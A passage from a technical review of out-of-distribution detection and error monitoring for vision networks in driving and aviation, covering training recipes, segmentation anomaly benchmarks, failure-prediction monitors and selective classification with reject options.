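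Label smoothing limits the gap between the correct class's logit and the others on every picture. It takes a small share ε of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all K classes. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target for a car is 0.933 for "car" and 0.033 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.933/0.033), or 3.3, and a wider gap increases it.

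Label smoothing and mixup can make unfamiliar objects harder to detect, because detection depends on a difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, and both methods lower confidence on the familiar ones. A network trained with label smoothing should give a clear photograph of a car a confidence of about 0.93. If it still gives a deer 0.94, any threshold that rejects the deer also rejects the car. This can happen even though both methods curb the overconfidence that ordinary training encourages, and even though mixup's blended images, such as a car combined with a cyclist, resemble easily made outliers on which a network learns to be unsure.

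The calibration of the TorchVision 2 network shows how far this can go. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 41 percentage points. The network is right 80.9% of the time, so it can overstate its confidence by at most 19.1 points on average, and most of the gap must be underconfidence on familiar images. It is still worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

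Krumpl and colleagues looked for the cause in the features of four networks. From ordinary training through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, the features became shorter and varied less, and their participation ratio fell. This ratio estimates how many directions the features really use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one has a variance of 1 and the other three have 0.1 each, the ratio is 1.6. In the TorchVision 2 network, the share of feature values near zero was more than a hundred times as large as after ordinary training.

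Shrinking alone would do no harm. If every logit, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, became half as large, the largest logit would still rank all the images in the same order and AUROC would not change. The damage comes from overlap. The largest logits of familiar images came down and bunched together, in the range where those of unfamiliar images already lay. For the unfamiliar plants and animals, the share of images that two detectors accepted (FPR95) rose steeply:

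| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes the logits. This works after ordinary training because the average feature value is almost constant across familiar images, while for unfamiliar ones it is lower and varies more. The regularised networks gradually lose this pattern, and with the last training recipe ReAct does worse than the plain logit it is meant to improve.

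The explanation fits the figures, but it is based on only four networks and on training changes that were made together. Label smoothing, for example, was tested only as part of TorchVision 2, so this comparison does not measure its separate effect. RegMixup also supports the explanation. It adds the MixUp loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it, so the network still trains on unblended pictures, which reward a wide gap. Its average AUROC was 0.881, close to that of ordinary training and well above MixUp's 0.841.

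### Matching the detector to the network

The damage is uneven, which an average over 21 detectors does not show. Krumpl's group split the variance in AUROC by source. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the pairing of training recipe and detector for 21%, the recipe alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. When they left out the images most similar to familiar ones, on which nearly every detector struggles, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

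These percentages would change with a different choice of training recipes or images. Even so, a ranking of detectors on one network is weak evidence of how they would rank on another, and most published rankings come from networks trained in the original way.

SCALE, which rescales the features, had the best average rank over the 56 networks but also one of the widest spreads. Like ReAct, it performed at or near its best on the original network. GRAM had the second-best average rank and varied less. It measures how the outputs within each layer vary together, in early layers as well as late ones, and compares this with what it recorded on training images. Compared with the original network, GRAM lost 1.7 points of AUROC on average, and fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, lost 2.2. Neither method depends much on how large the feature values are,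 which is what the regularisers change most.

The comparison favored some of the less steady detectors, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the settings of ReAct, SCALE and several others separately for each network, on a validation set that contained unfamiliar images. A developer who keeps the default settings, or tunes them on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image, might see larger losses.

Steadiness also has a price for a safety engineer, who cares about every wrong label and not only about new kinds of object. This table gives AUROC for three tasks, over the same networks:

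| Score | Familiar images: right or wrong label | Unfamiliar against correctly labelled familiar | Unfamiliar against mislabelled familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether the familiar images they are compared with are easy or hard. The tradeoff is that it does no better than chance at detecting when the network has mislabelled something familiar. It would give no warning about the European road sign that a network never learned despite having it in the training set. Softmax confidence is the best of the three at catching such mistakes, but it does not reliably distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A component that has to catch both kinds of error needs both kinds of score, as the weakness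 of feature density in rain and dusk also suggested.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which detectors will suit a given network. They varied the architecture, the loss and the training dataset, and grouped the unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the familiar ones. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at recognising familiar images that the network had misclassified, on every architecture. For detecting new kinds of image on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes led when the images were similar to familiar ones, and scores based on distances in feature space caught up as the images became stranger. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading methods for new kinds of image measured how much of a feature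 vector is lost when it is reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

They relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pull the features of each class together while the class averages spread out evenly. One of their eight measures of it is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of features around their class averages, Σ_B the covariance of the class averages themselves, Σ_B⁺ its pseudo-inverse and C the number of classes. A low value means tight, well-separated classes. This is different from the compression that MixUp causes. If a recipe merely halved all the features, both covariances would fall to a quarter and the measure would stay the same.

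Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model on one convolutional architecture to recommend a shortlist of detectors from the eight measures alone, and applied it to another architecture. They report that the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single detector did. This would be useful because it requires no unfamiliar images for the new network. However, they scored each shortlist by its best member, so adding detectors cannot lower the score. Developers must still choose one detector from the list without knowing what the car will meet. All the networks also learned from small images, and the losses they compared did not include MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing.

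The effect of simpler changes to the score also depends on the network. When Galil and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with the largest logit, detection got worse for most of their 525 classifiers but improved by 10.6% for the best one, a large vision transformer.

### Distillation, pretraining and scale

The two surveys of public classifiers are most convincing where they compare pairs of networks that differ in a single choice. Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities and not just the correct label, performed well in both. Of the training methods compared, it improved the detection of unfamiliar classes the most at nearly all difficulty levels except the easiest. On familiar images, it made confidence a better guide to correctness, even when the teacher's confidence was a worse guide than the student's.

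This is surprising given the results for MixUp and label smoothing, since a teacher's probabilities also soften the labels. The difference may be that the teacher softens them differently for each picture. It might give a blurred van a probability of 0.2 for "truck" and zero for "cyclist", whereas label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability. Neither survey tests this explanation, and the reason remains an open question.

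Pretraining on ImageNet-21k before training on the 1,000 familiar classes also helped, and at the easiest levels it helped more than distillation did. But the unfamiliar test classes also came from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on it had already learned labels for many of them and may have been trained on the test photographs themselves. The result therefore doesn't cleanly measure how the network handles novelty. A similar doubt applies to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Without any training on the 1,000 classes, its best version detected unfamiliar classes better than 96% of the other networks did, but the captioned images it was trained on probably show most of the objects in the test.

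For a car, some overlap between the pretraining data and the test's unknown objects is useful. If the pretraining photographs included deer, the features for deer may stay separate from those for cyclists even though the final network has no class for deer. Developers can therefore benefit from photographs of objects they never thought of. But the test can't show how the network handles objects that are also missing from the pretraining data, where an unknown unknown is most likely to go undetected. To measure that, testers would have to remove whole classes from the pretraining data or photograph objects that didn't exist when the data was collected.

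Vision transformers did best in both surveys, but only with certain training recipes. Other recipes gave ordinary results with a similar amount of data, so neither the architecture nor the amount of data explains the success. Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes can't fully explain it either, because one successful recipe, from Chen and colleagues (2022), uses no pretraining. That recipe also leaves out strong augmentation, which fits what the ResNet-50 study found about MixUp and CutMix.

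Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNet-50 networks but no better at detection on average, and detectors such as ReAct performed considerably worse on them. Four networks are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since many of the 21 detectors were developed on convolutional networks.

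Network size has no consistent effect. In the survey of 523 classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that larger networks were better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones in some families and worse in others. Li and colleagues count scale among the remedies that do not fix the underlying mismatch, but their measurements give some reason for hope. For the two vision transformers they examined, irrelevant directions in the features, rather than missing information, caused almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the best attainable result.

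### The choices side by side

All of this evidence comes from classifying photographs. None of these studies trained a network for driving or landing, so the last column lists reasons for caution rather than measured failures.

| Choice | Expected effect on detection | Strength of evidence | Doubt for driving or aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the most accurate network | Helps among weak networks, little guidance among good ones | Good: two large studies agree on the second part | Accuracy on a few road classes may demand less detailed features than 1,000 classes do |
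| Distorting images but keeping labels | None, or a slight improvement | Moderate: one controlled study, some networks trained for longer | Distortions that imitate fog may also teach the network to ignore real changes in the scene |
| MixUp and CutMix | Harmful, above all for scores based on logits or large feature values | Good for ResNet-50, limited elsewhere | Object detectors work on boxes, where blending has different effects |
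| Label smoothing | Probably harmful for scores based on logits | Weak: tested only together with other changes | With few classes, the limit on the gap between logits is tighter |
| Strong adversarial training | Harmful; very mild forms have little effect | Moderate | A team may still need it against tampered road signs |
| Distillation | Helpful | Moderate: matched pairs, cause unknown | A teacher trained on the same fleet data shares the student's gaps |
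| Pretraining on a larger collection | Helpful for objects in that collection | Moderate, weakened by overlap with the test | Web photographs rarely resemble lidar data or a view from a cockpit |
| Larger network or vision transformer | Depends on the recipe and the detector | Mixed | Hardware in a vehicle may rule out the networks that did best |

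## Unknown and missed objects in detection and segmentation

A network that classifies whole images always gives an answer, so a monitor always has a score to examine, even if the score is misleading. An object detector must first locate the object. It may draw a box around a deer and label it "cyclist" with high confidence. It may also treat the deer as background and output nothing, in which case the planner receives no record of the deer and the monitor has no score to check.

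A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, has similar problems. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), one such network was shown a tiger in a street scene and predicted "person" with high confidence. The network can't omit the tiger, but it could label it "road" or "vegetation", which would mislead the planner as badly as omitting it would.

### How objects become background

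YOLOv8, a widely used detector, looks for objects on three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, which gives 8,400 positions per image. During training, a program matches a small share of these positions to the boxes annotators drew. The loss treats all the others as background and pushes their class scores towards zero.

If a training image contains an unlabelled deer, the positions that cover it count as background. The usual loss for a class score p at such a position is −log(1 − p), which is 0.92 for a score of 0.6 but 0.05 for a score of 0.05, so the network learns to score deer as background. Researchers call this background absorption. Adding road images to the training set can therefore make a detector worse at detecting deer if the new images contain unlabelled deer.

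Segmentation datasets avoid part of this problem. Annotators usually mark pixels that fit none of the classes as "void", and developers leave those pixels out of the loss. The network therefore isn't trained to label a deer as road, but it learns nothing else about deer and still has to assign every pixel to one of its classes.

Developers can counter background absorption by having the detector find objects separately from classifying them. Its first stage proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. Developers can train this stage only on boxes that overlap a labelled object, and have it predict how well each box fits. An unlabelled deer then never serves as a negative example, as it still would if they only removed the class labels. If a box is predicted to fit well but matches no known class, the detector can report an unknown object.

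This stage still learns what an object looks like from the labelled classes. It may propose boxes around shadows and manhole covers and miss things without a clear outline, such as smoke. The depth-based boxes in FuzzRisk are also independent of class, but they come from geometry, so they depend less on what the annotators labelled.

### A novelty score for every pixel

Segmentation networks compute class scores at every pixel, so developers can turn softmax confidence, entropy or feature density into a map of how unfamiliar each part of the image looks. An object doesn't have to pass a detection threshold to appear on this map.

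Fishyscapes was the first public benchmark for such maps. Blum and colleagues started from networks trained on the 19 classes of the Cityscapes street photographs. One test set pastes dogs, cows, sofas and other objects into Cityscapes images. Another, based on an older dataset called Lost and Found, has real photographs of small obstacles on German streets. The main measure is average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, computed over pixels. Guessing gives an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels, which was only 0.3% in the real photographs. These were some of the first scores, in percent:

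| Method | AP, pasted objects | AP, real obstacles | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.9 | 1.8 | 80.3 |
| Mutual information with dropout | 48.7 | 9.8 | 73.8 |
| Extra class trained on void pixels | 45.0 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet network trained on void pixels | 31.3 | 34.3 | 70.5 |
| Feature density | 62.1 | 4.3 | 80.3 |

The last column is the mean intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes. The IoU for a class is the area that the prediction and the ground truth share, divided by the area that either covers. The three methods that did best on real obstacles all needed special training, which lowered mean IoU by 6.5 to 9.9 points.

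Feature density did best on the pasted objects, but it may have partly detected the pasting itself. Blum and colleagues updated a third test set every three months with new objects from the web. Between March and June 2019, they made the pasted objects blend in better, and the AP of feature density fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The AP of softmax confidence hardly changed, so the new objects were probably not much harder to detect overall.

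*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. One of its two tracks has 100 pictures from the web with 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 pictures of 31 kinds of obstacle on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

Pixel scores give most weight to large objects, so Chan and colleagues also counted connected regions. A true region counts as found (TP) if the flagged area overlaps it by more than a threshold, and otherwise as missed (FN). A flagged region counts as false (FP) if too little of it covers anything unknown. The region score is

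F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

averaged over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. The first results, again in percent, were:

| Method | Unknown objects: AP | Unknown objects: F₁ | Obstacles: AP | Obstacles: F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Feature density | 37.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
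| Training on outliers for high entropy | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Image resynthesis generates a new picture from the predicted labels and looks for differences from the original, on the assumption that the new picture won't correctly reproduce objects the network has mislabeled. Training on outliers did far better than any other method. The ensemble, which did well on many whole-image tests, came last or nearly last.

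The best method had an AP of 85.5%, but at an overlap threshold of 0.5 it missed 115 of the 262 unknown regions and added 421 false ones. A single object in this track can fill up to 40% of the image, so a method can score well by pixels while missing small objects.

These benchmarks also reverse the definition of FPR95, using it for the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. The best result on the obstacle track was 0.8%. Even at that rate, the method wrongly flags about 2.7 pixels for every one it flags correctly, because the images contain over 300 times as many normal road pixels as obstacle pixels.

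### Regions that no known class claims

A method that scores each pixel separately ignores which pixels belong to the same object. Mask2Former, a newer type of segmentation network, first divides the image into regions and then classifies each region as a whole. It outputs a fixed number of masks. Mask n has a value mₙ between 0 and 1 at each pixel and one set of class probabilities pₙ(k), which includes a probability for "void". The score for class k at a pixel is

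s_k = Σₙ pₙ(k) · mₙ

*RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", treats a pixel as unknown if every known class has a low score there. It measures novelty as −Σ_k s_k, where s_k is the pixel's score for known class k after a function limits it.

Suppose a mask has a value of 0.95 on a car and gives "void" a probability of 0.02. The known classes have a total score of 0.93. On a deer, a mask might have a value of 0.9 and give probabilities of 0.9 to "void", 0.08 to "cyclist" and 0.02 to "car", while the road mask has a value of 0.05 and gives "road" a probability of 0.98. The known classes now total 0.14, so the deer stands out. Rescaling these scores to sum to one would raise "cyclist" to 0.52 and remove most of the evidence that the object is unknown. This may be one reason why, as *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) reports, plain softmax confidence works badly on top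 of Mask2Former.

The design counters background absorption because it treats "road" as a class and flags any pixel that no class's mask covers. If the network leaves a gap in its road mask where the deer stands, and no other mask covers the gap, the method flags the deer. But the method fails if the road mask covers the deer, or if the network gives the deer its own mask and labels it "cyclist" with a probability of 0.94. Feature collapse can cause either failure.

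*Maskomaly* (2023) computes its anomaly map from the outputs of a finished network. Other versions add training on outliers. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) uses a network further trained to give objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, low scores for the known classes. It also fills gaps in the road mask and discards alarms outside the road. This removes false alarms from buildings and sky, but also any warning about a deer on the verge that is about to cross. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) combines outlier masks with an attention layer that processes foreground and background separately, and adds a step that removes false positives. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) builds on the same architecture and adds a model trained on images and text.

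### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Scores on both benchmarks have risen a lot. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that RPL, a 2023 method, has an AP of 92.5% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes and 70.6% on the real obstacles. But in the same comparison, softmax confidence reaches 40.3% on the real obstacles, up from 1.8% in 2019. Part of the rise must therefore come from better underlying networks or different test images, not from better novelty scores.

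*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) lists an F₁ of 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, compared with 54.2% for the best method in 2021. It also claims further gains for its own method. Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis scores remain below 12%.

Methods trained on outliers still lead overall. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training. On the obstacle track, its AP was 4.7 points higher than Maskomaly's and close to that of the outlier-trained methods. On the real obstacles of Fishyscapes, which are more relevant for a car, it had a higher AP than all of them, but they did much better on the pasted objects. The paper attributes this to the pasted images being artificial, which fits the drop that Blum and colleagues saw in 2019.

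A method's ranking also depends on the measure. The method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) ranked first on SegmentMeIfYouCan by FPR95 and F₁, but fourth by AP and sixth by overlap with the true regions. A developer should choose the measure before looking at the leaderboard. Region scores reflect what matters on a road better than pixel scores do.

### What the road benchmarks leave out

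Most of the test images show clear weather. Chan and colleagues collected 85 more images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the images differed too much from the training data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the older benchmarks for lacking difficult conditions and proposes one with varied weather and more complex scenes. Unknown objects are harder for a monitor to detect in fog, because the fog makes everything else look unfamiliar too.

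The benchmarks also define novelty by class. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts unusual situations into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. An unknown animal belongs to the object level, while a tree that has fallen across the street belongs to the scene level because a familiar thing is in the wrong place. A network that labels the tree "vegetation" is right, so its novelty score should stay low, but the car still has to stop. Although the obstacle track was meant to include known classes too, Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that also count as unknown. Single photographs can't show scenarios that unfold over time, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer.

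Newer datasets fill some of these gaps. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) labels known classes and anomalies in the same images, so testers can check whether better detection of unknown objects reduces accuracy on known ones. It also adds a test set of image sequences. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, covers one 3D dataset and five made of ordinary images. Chan and colleagues warn that a good score can't certify a system for the road, because their images don't come close to covering every type of anomaly.

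### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

All these methods look for unfamiliar things. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, instead try to predict whether a detector has missed a person, familiar or not. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's view of an image with that of DINO, a large vision network that learned from images without labels:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor takes its internal features from the three grids.
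2. DINO turns the same image into 768 numbers.
3. Attention layers combine the three grids and relate them to DINO's numbers.
4. Two small networks reduce the combined detector features and DINO's numbers to lists of 64 numbers each, a and b.
5. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), and raises an alarm if it is too low.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 COCO images containing people to develop the monitor, keeping a tenth for validation and training on the rest. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person, meaning that none of its boxes overlapped that person with an IoU of at least 0.5. Training made the two lists more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stayed fixed. They set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of safe validation images, which gave a cosine of 0.843.

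Measuring the angle between the lists is meant to make the alarm go off by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.125 of zero, so two unrelated lists would almost certainly trigger the alarm. But the trained networks are not guaranteed to produce unrelated lists for a new kind of image.

The main measure is the share of people that YOLOv8 finds in the images the monitor accepts. COCO-O, the source of the unfamiliar images, shows known objects in six different styles and conditions. Here are some of the results:

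| Test images | No monitor | KGFP | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Average over all six COCO-O sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. The AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.929, compared with 0.543 for the best detector based on unfamiliarity, which shows that novelty is a poor predictor of misses on familiar images.

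The monitor mostly failed on unfamiliar images. YOLOv8 still missed about two in three people in the COCO-O images that the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives recall as about 85% on both ordinary photographs and new visual domains, but its results show 34.2% on the new domains. Rain is more relevant to driving than cartoons are, and the gain in rain was 5.3 points.

Even the gain on ordinary photographs needs a caveat, because the label depends on how many people are in the picture. If a detector finds each person with an independent probability of 0.9, it misses someone in 10% of pictures with one person and in 65% of pictures with ten. A monitor can therefore do well partly by rejecting pictures of crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing label may be too coarse, and suggest predicting the number or location of the misses instead.

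The angle seems to matter little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier on the same two sets of features, recall on ordinary photographs fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%. A classifier that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the detector's actual failures and combining both networks' features.

Dario and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to predict misses, a false-negative detector for traffic signs that Rahman and colleagues published in 2019. Zimmermann and colleagues also describe how Yang's group predicts misses from the detector's own uncertainty and how Yatbaz's group monitors the early layers of 3D detectors. Such methods can't recover information that the detector has discarded, but a second network such as DINO may have kept it. However, DINO depends on the same camera, and running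 it adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

KGFP was also trained only on missed people, so it hasn't been taught to raise an alarm for a missed deer. Prototype-based detectors, such as the one Sinhamahapatra and colleagues published in 2025, suit that problem better. They store typical features of each known class, computed by a large vision network, and flag parts of an image that resemble none of them. They need no examples of failures, and they show where the unfamiliar object is. But they don't check the object detector's output, so they flag a deer that it has already boxed and don't flag a pedestrian that it has missed. A developer who wants to catch both missed pedestrians and unfamiliar objects would need both monitors.

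### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested whether different kinds of monitors complement each other, using one for each of the three boundaries they distinguish: the design domain, the training distribution and the model's scope. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, which for instance starts 3 nautical miles out and allows up to 10 degrees of roll. The distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The model-scope monitor records the range of logits in correct training detections and rejects any detection whose logits fall outside it. This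 kind of monitor has nothing to check when the detector outputs no box. An empty output is suspicious on a landing approach, because there should be a runway ahead, but it is normal on an empty road.

An output counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box, and a box must have an IoU of at least 0.7 with the runway to count as correct. Safety gain is the share of all images that have a wrong output and that the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share with a wrong output that it accepts, and availability cost is the share with a correct output that it rejects. The last column follows from the other three:

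| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

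Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Together, the three monitors reject about half of the wrong outputs. But they also reject correct outputs on 31.1% of all images, and the outputs they accept are hardly more reliable than those of the model without monitors. The combined safety gain was 9.7%, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have given 8.2%. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at detecting errors.

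The design-domain monitor isn't meant to predict errors, and the other two are deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

They then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths, leaving the position data unchanged so that the design-domain monitor couldn't help. The distribution monitor now caught far more errors, but often by rejecting almost everything. With the mildest added noise, it rejected every wrong output (31.9% of all images), but also correct outputs on another 67.9%. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images. The distribution monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images, fewer than random rejection at the same rate would have caught, and the model-scope monitor caught errors on 6.2%. Together they still accepted wrong outputs on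 27.5% of all images.

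## Rejecting a prediction and what the system does next

A monitor's alarm protects people only if it changes what the vehicle does. The usual first step is to add a reject option, the standard way to make a learned component fail safely. The component can then output "no prediction", and the planner needs an instruction for that output, just as it does for "pedestrian" and "car".

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a selective classification system as a classifier f, a confidence score c and a threshold τ. For an input x, the system outputs f(x) if c(x) is at least τ and rejects the prediction otherwise. The score can be the softmax confidence, the energy, a feature density or the output of a separate monitor.

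### Coverage and selective risk

For N test images, let aᵢ be 1 if the component accepts image i and 0 if it rejects it. Let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

selective risk = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a threshold rejects 200 images, including 76 of the errors. The system accepts the other 800 images, so coverage is 80%. It gets 24 of those 800 wrong, so selective risk is 3%, compared with 10% without rejection.

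A stricter threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if it removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. Suppose the remaining 24 errors all have very high scores, and the developers raise τ until the component accepts only 400 images. Selective risk then rises to 24/400, or 6%. Confident errors like these can keep a network such as EfficientNet-V2-XL below 95% accuracy at every coverage level.

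Traub and his co-authors add a third quantity, the generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all N images:

generalized risk = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ = coverage × selective risk

In the first example it is 2.4%. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, while generalized risk is the chance that the next image, whatever it shows, leads to an undetected error.

The difference matters when researchers compare methods over all thresholds. The most common summary averages the selective risk over every coverage from 0 to 1. Among 1,000 images, an error with the highest score counts about 11 times as much as an error with a middling score, because it is still included when only a handful of images are accepted. If the average uses generalized risk, the factor is 2. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching to their measure, the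 average of generalized risk, changed the ranking substantially on five of them. A safety engineer may want confident errors to count for more, but the factor of 11 comes largely from thresholds no vehicle would use, such as one that accepts a single image in a thousand. The engineer should look at the coverage and selective risk at the threshold the car will use.

### Learning when to reject

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, trains the classifier and the rejection rule together. A shared network body feeds two heads. One predicts the class, and the other outputs a number g(x) between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). With Lᵢ as the ordinary loss on image i, m as the number of images and c₀ as the coverage the developers want, the main part of the training loss is

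Σᵢ Lᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ · max(0, c₀ − (1/m) Σᵢ g(xᵢ))²

The first term is a smooth version of selective risk. Alone, it would reward the network for accepting a few easy images and rejecting everything else, so the second term penalises average acceptance below the target. If the target is 0.8 and the average is 0.7, the penalty is 0.01λ. The developers also train a third head to classify every image, using the ordinary loss, so that the body learns from images the network will reject. They discard this head after training.

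This lets training focus on the images the network will have to label. But c₀ is the target share of familiar images to accept, so at 0.8 the network learns to reject roughly the hardest fifth of its training set. Nothing in the loss teaches it to lower g for an unfamiliar object such as a deer.

ConfidNet, published by Corbière and colleagues in 2019, keeps a trained classifier and adds a small network that takes the classifier's features as input and learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose an image shows a cyclist and the classifier outputs 0.94 for "car", 0.04 for "pedestrian" and 0.02 for "cyclist". Its softmax confidence is 0.94, but the probability of the true class is only 0.02. The true class is known during training, so the small network can be trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and 0.02. A perfect prediction would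 expose many confident errors, because with K classes, a true-class probability below 1/K always means the label is wrong, and one above 1/2 always means it is right.

Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, train a separate monitor that looks at the image itself:

1. The developers train the classifier but hold back part of the training data.
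2. They run the classifier on the held-back images and compute the loss for each, −log p, where p is the probability of the true class.
3. They label an image "high loss" if its loss exceeds a threshold t. A wrong prediction means that p is below 0.5 and the loss above 0.693, so any t below 0.693 marks every error, along with some hesitant correct predictions.
4. A second network learns to predict this label from the image.
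5. In use, the system rejects any image that the second network assigns to the high-loss group.

They tested it on a small network for German traffic signs in 43 classes, against a plain softmax threshold of 0.8. The last row follows from their other figures:

| | No rejection | Loss monitor | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 0% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Errors caught | 0% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
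| Selective risk | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The monitor caught errors at every level of confidence, including some above 0.8, which the softmax threshold misses by definition. But it also rejected 41% of the correct predictions, against 8% for the threshold, and it rejected three rare classes of sign completely. The predictions it accepted were less reliable than those the threshold accepted. Scholz and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it shows that a monitor can learn to recognise some confident errors, though not yet that this is worth the lost coverage.

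SelectiveNet, ConfidNet and the loss monitor all learn from images with a known correct class, which limits what they can do about unknown unknowns. A deer has no true class among car, pedestrian and cyclist, so ConfidNet has no target for it. Developers could set the target to zero, but that would be training on outliers, which raises the same doubt about whether the training transfers to other kinds of object. ConfidNet is also affected by feature collapse because it uses the classifier's features.

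The loss monitor has its own features, but it has learned only which traffic signs are hard for the classifier. Scholz and his co-authors require its training data to come from the same distribution as the classifier's. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor for missed people had the same weakness and helped little with cartoons and sketches.

### Planning for errors

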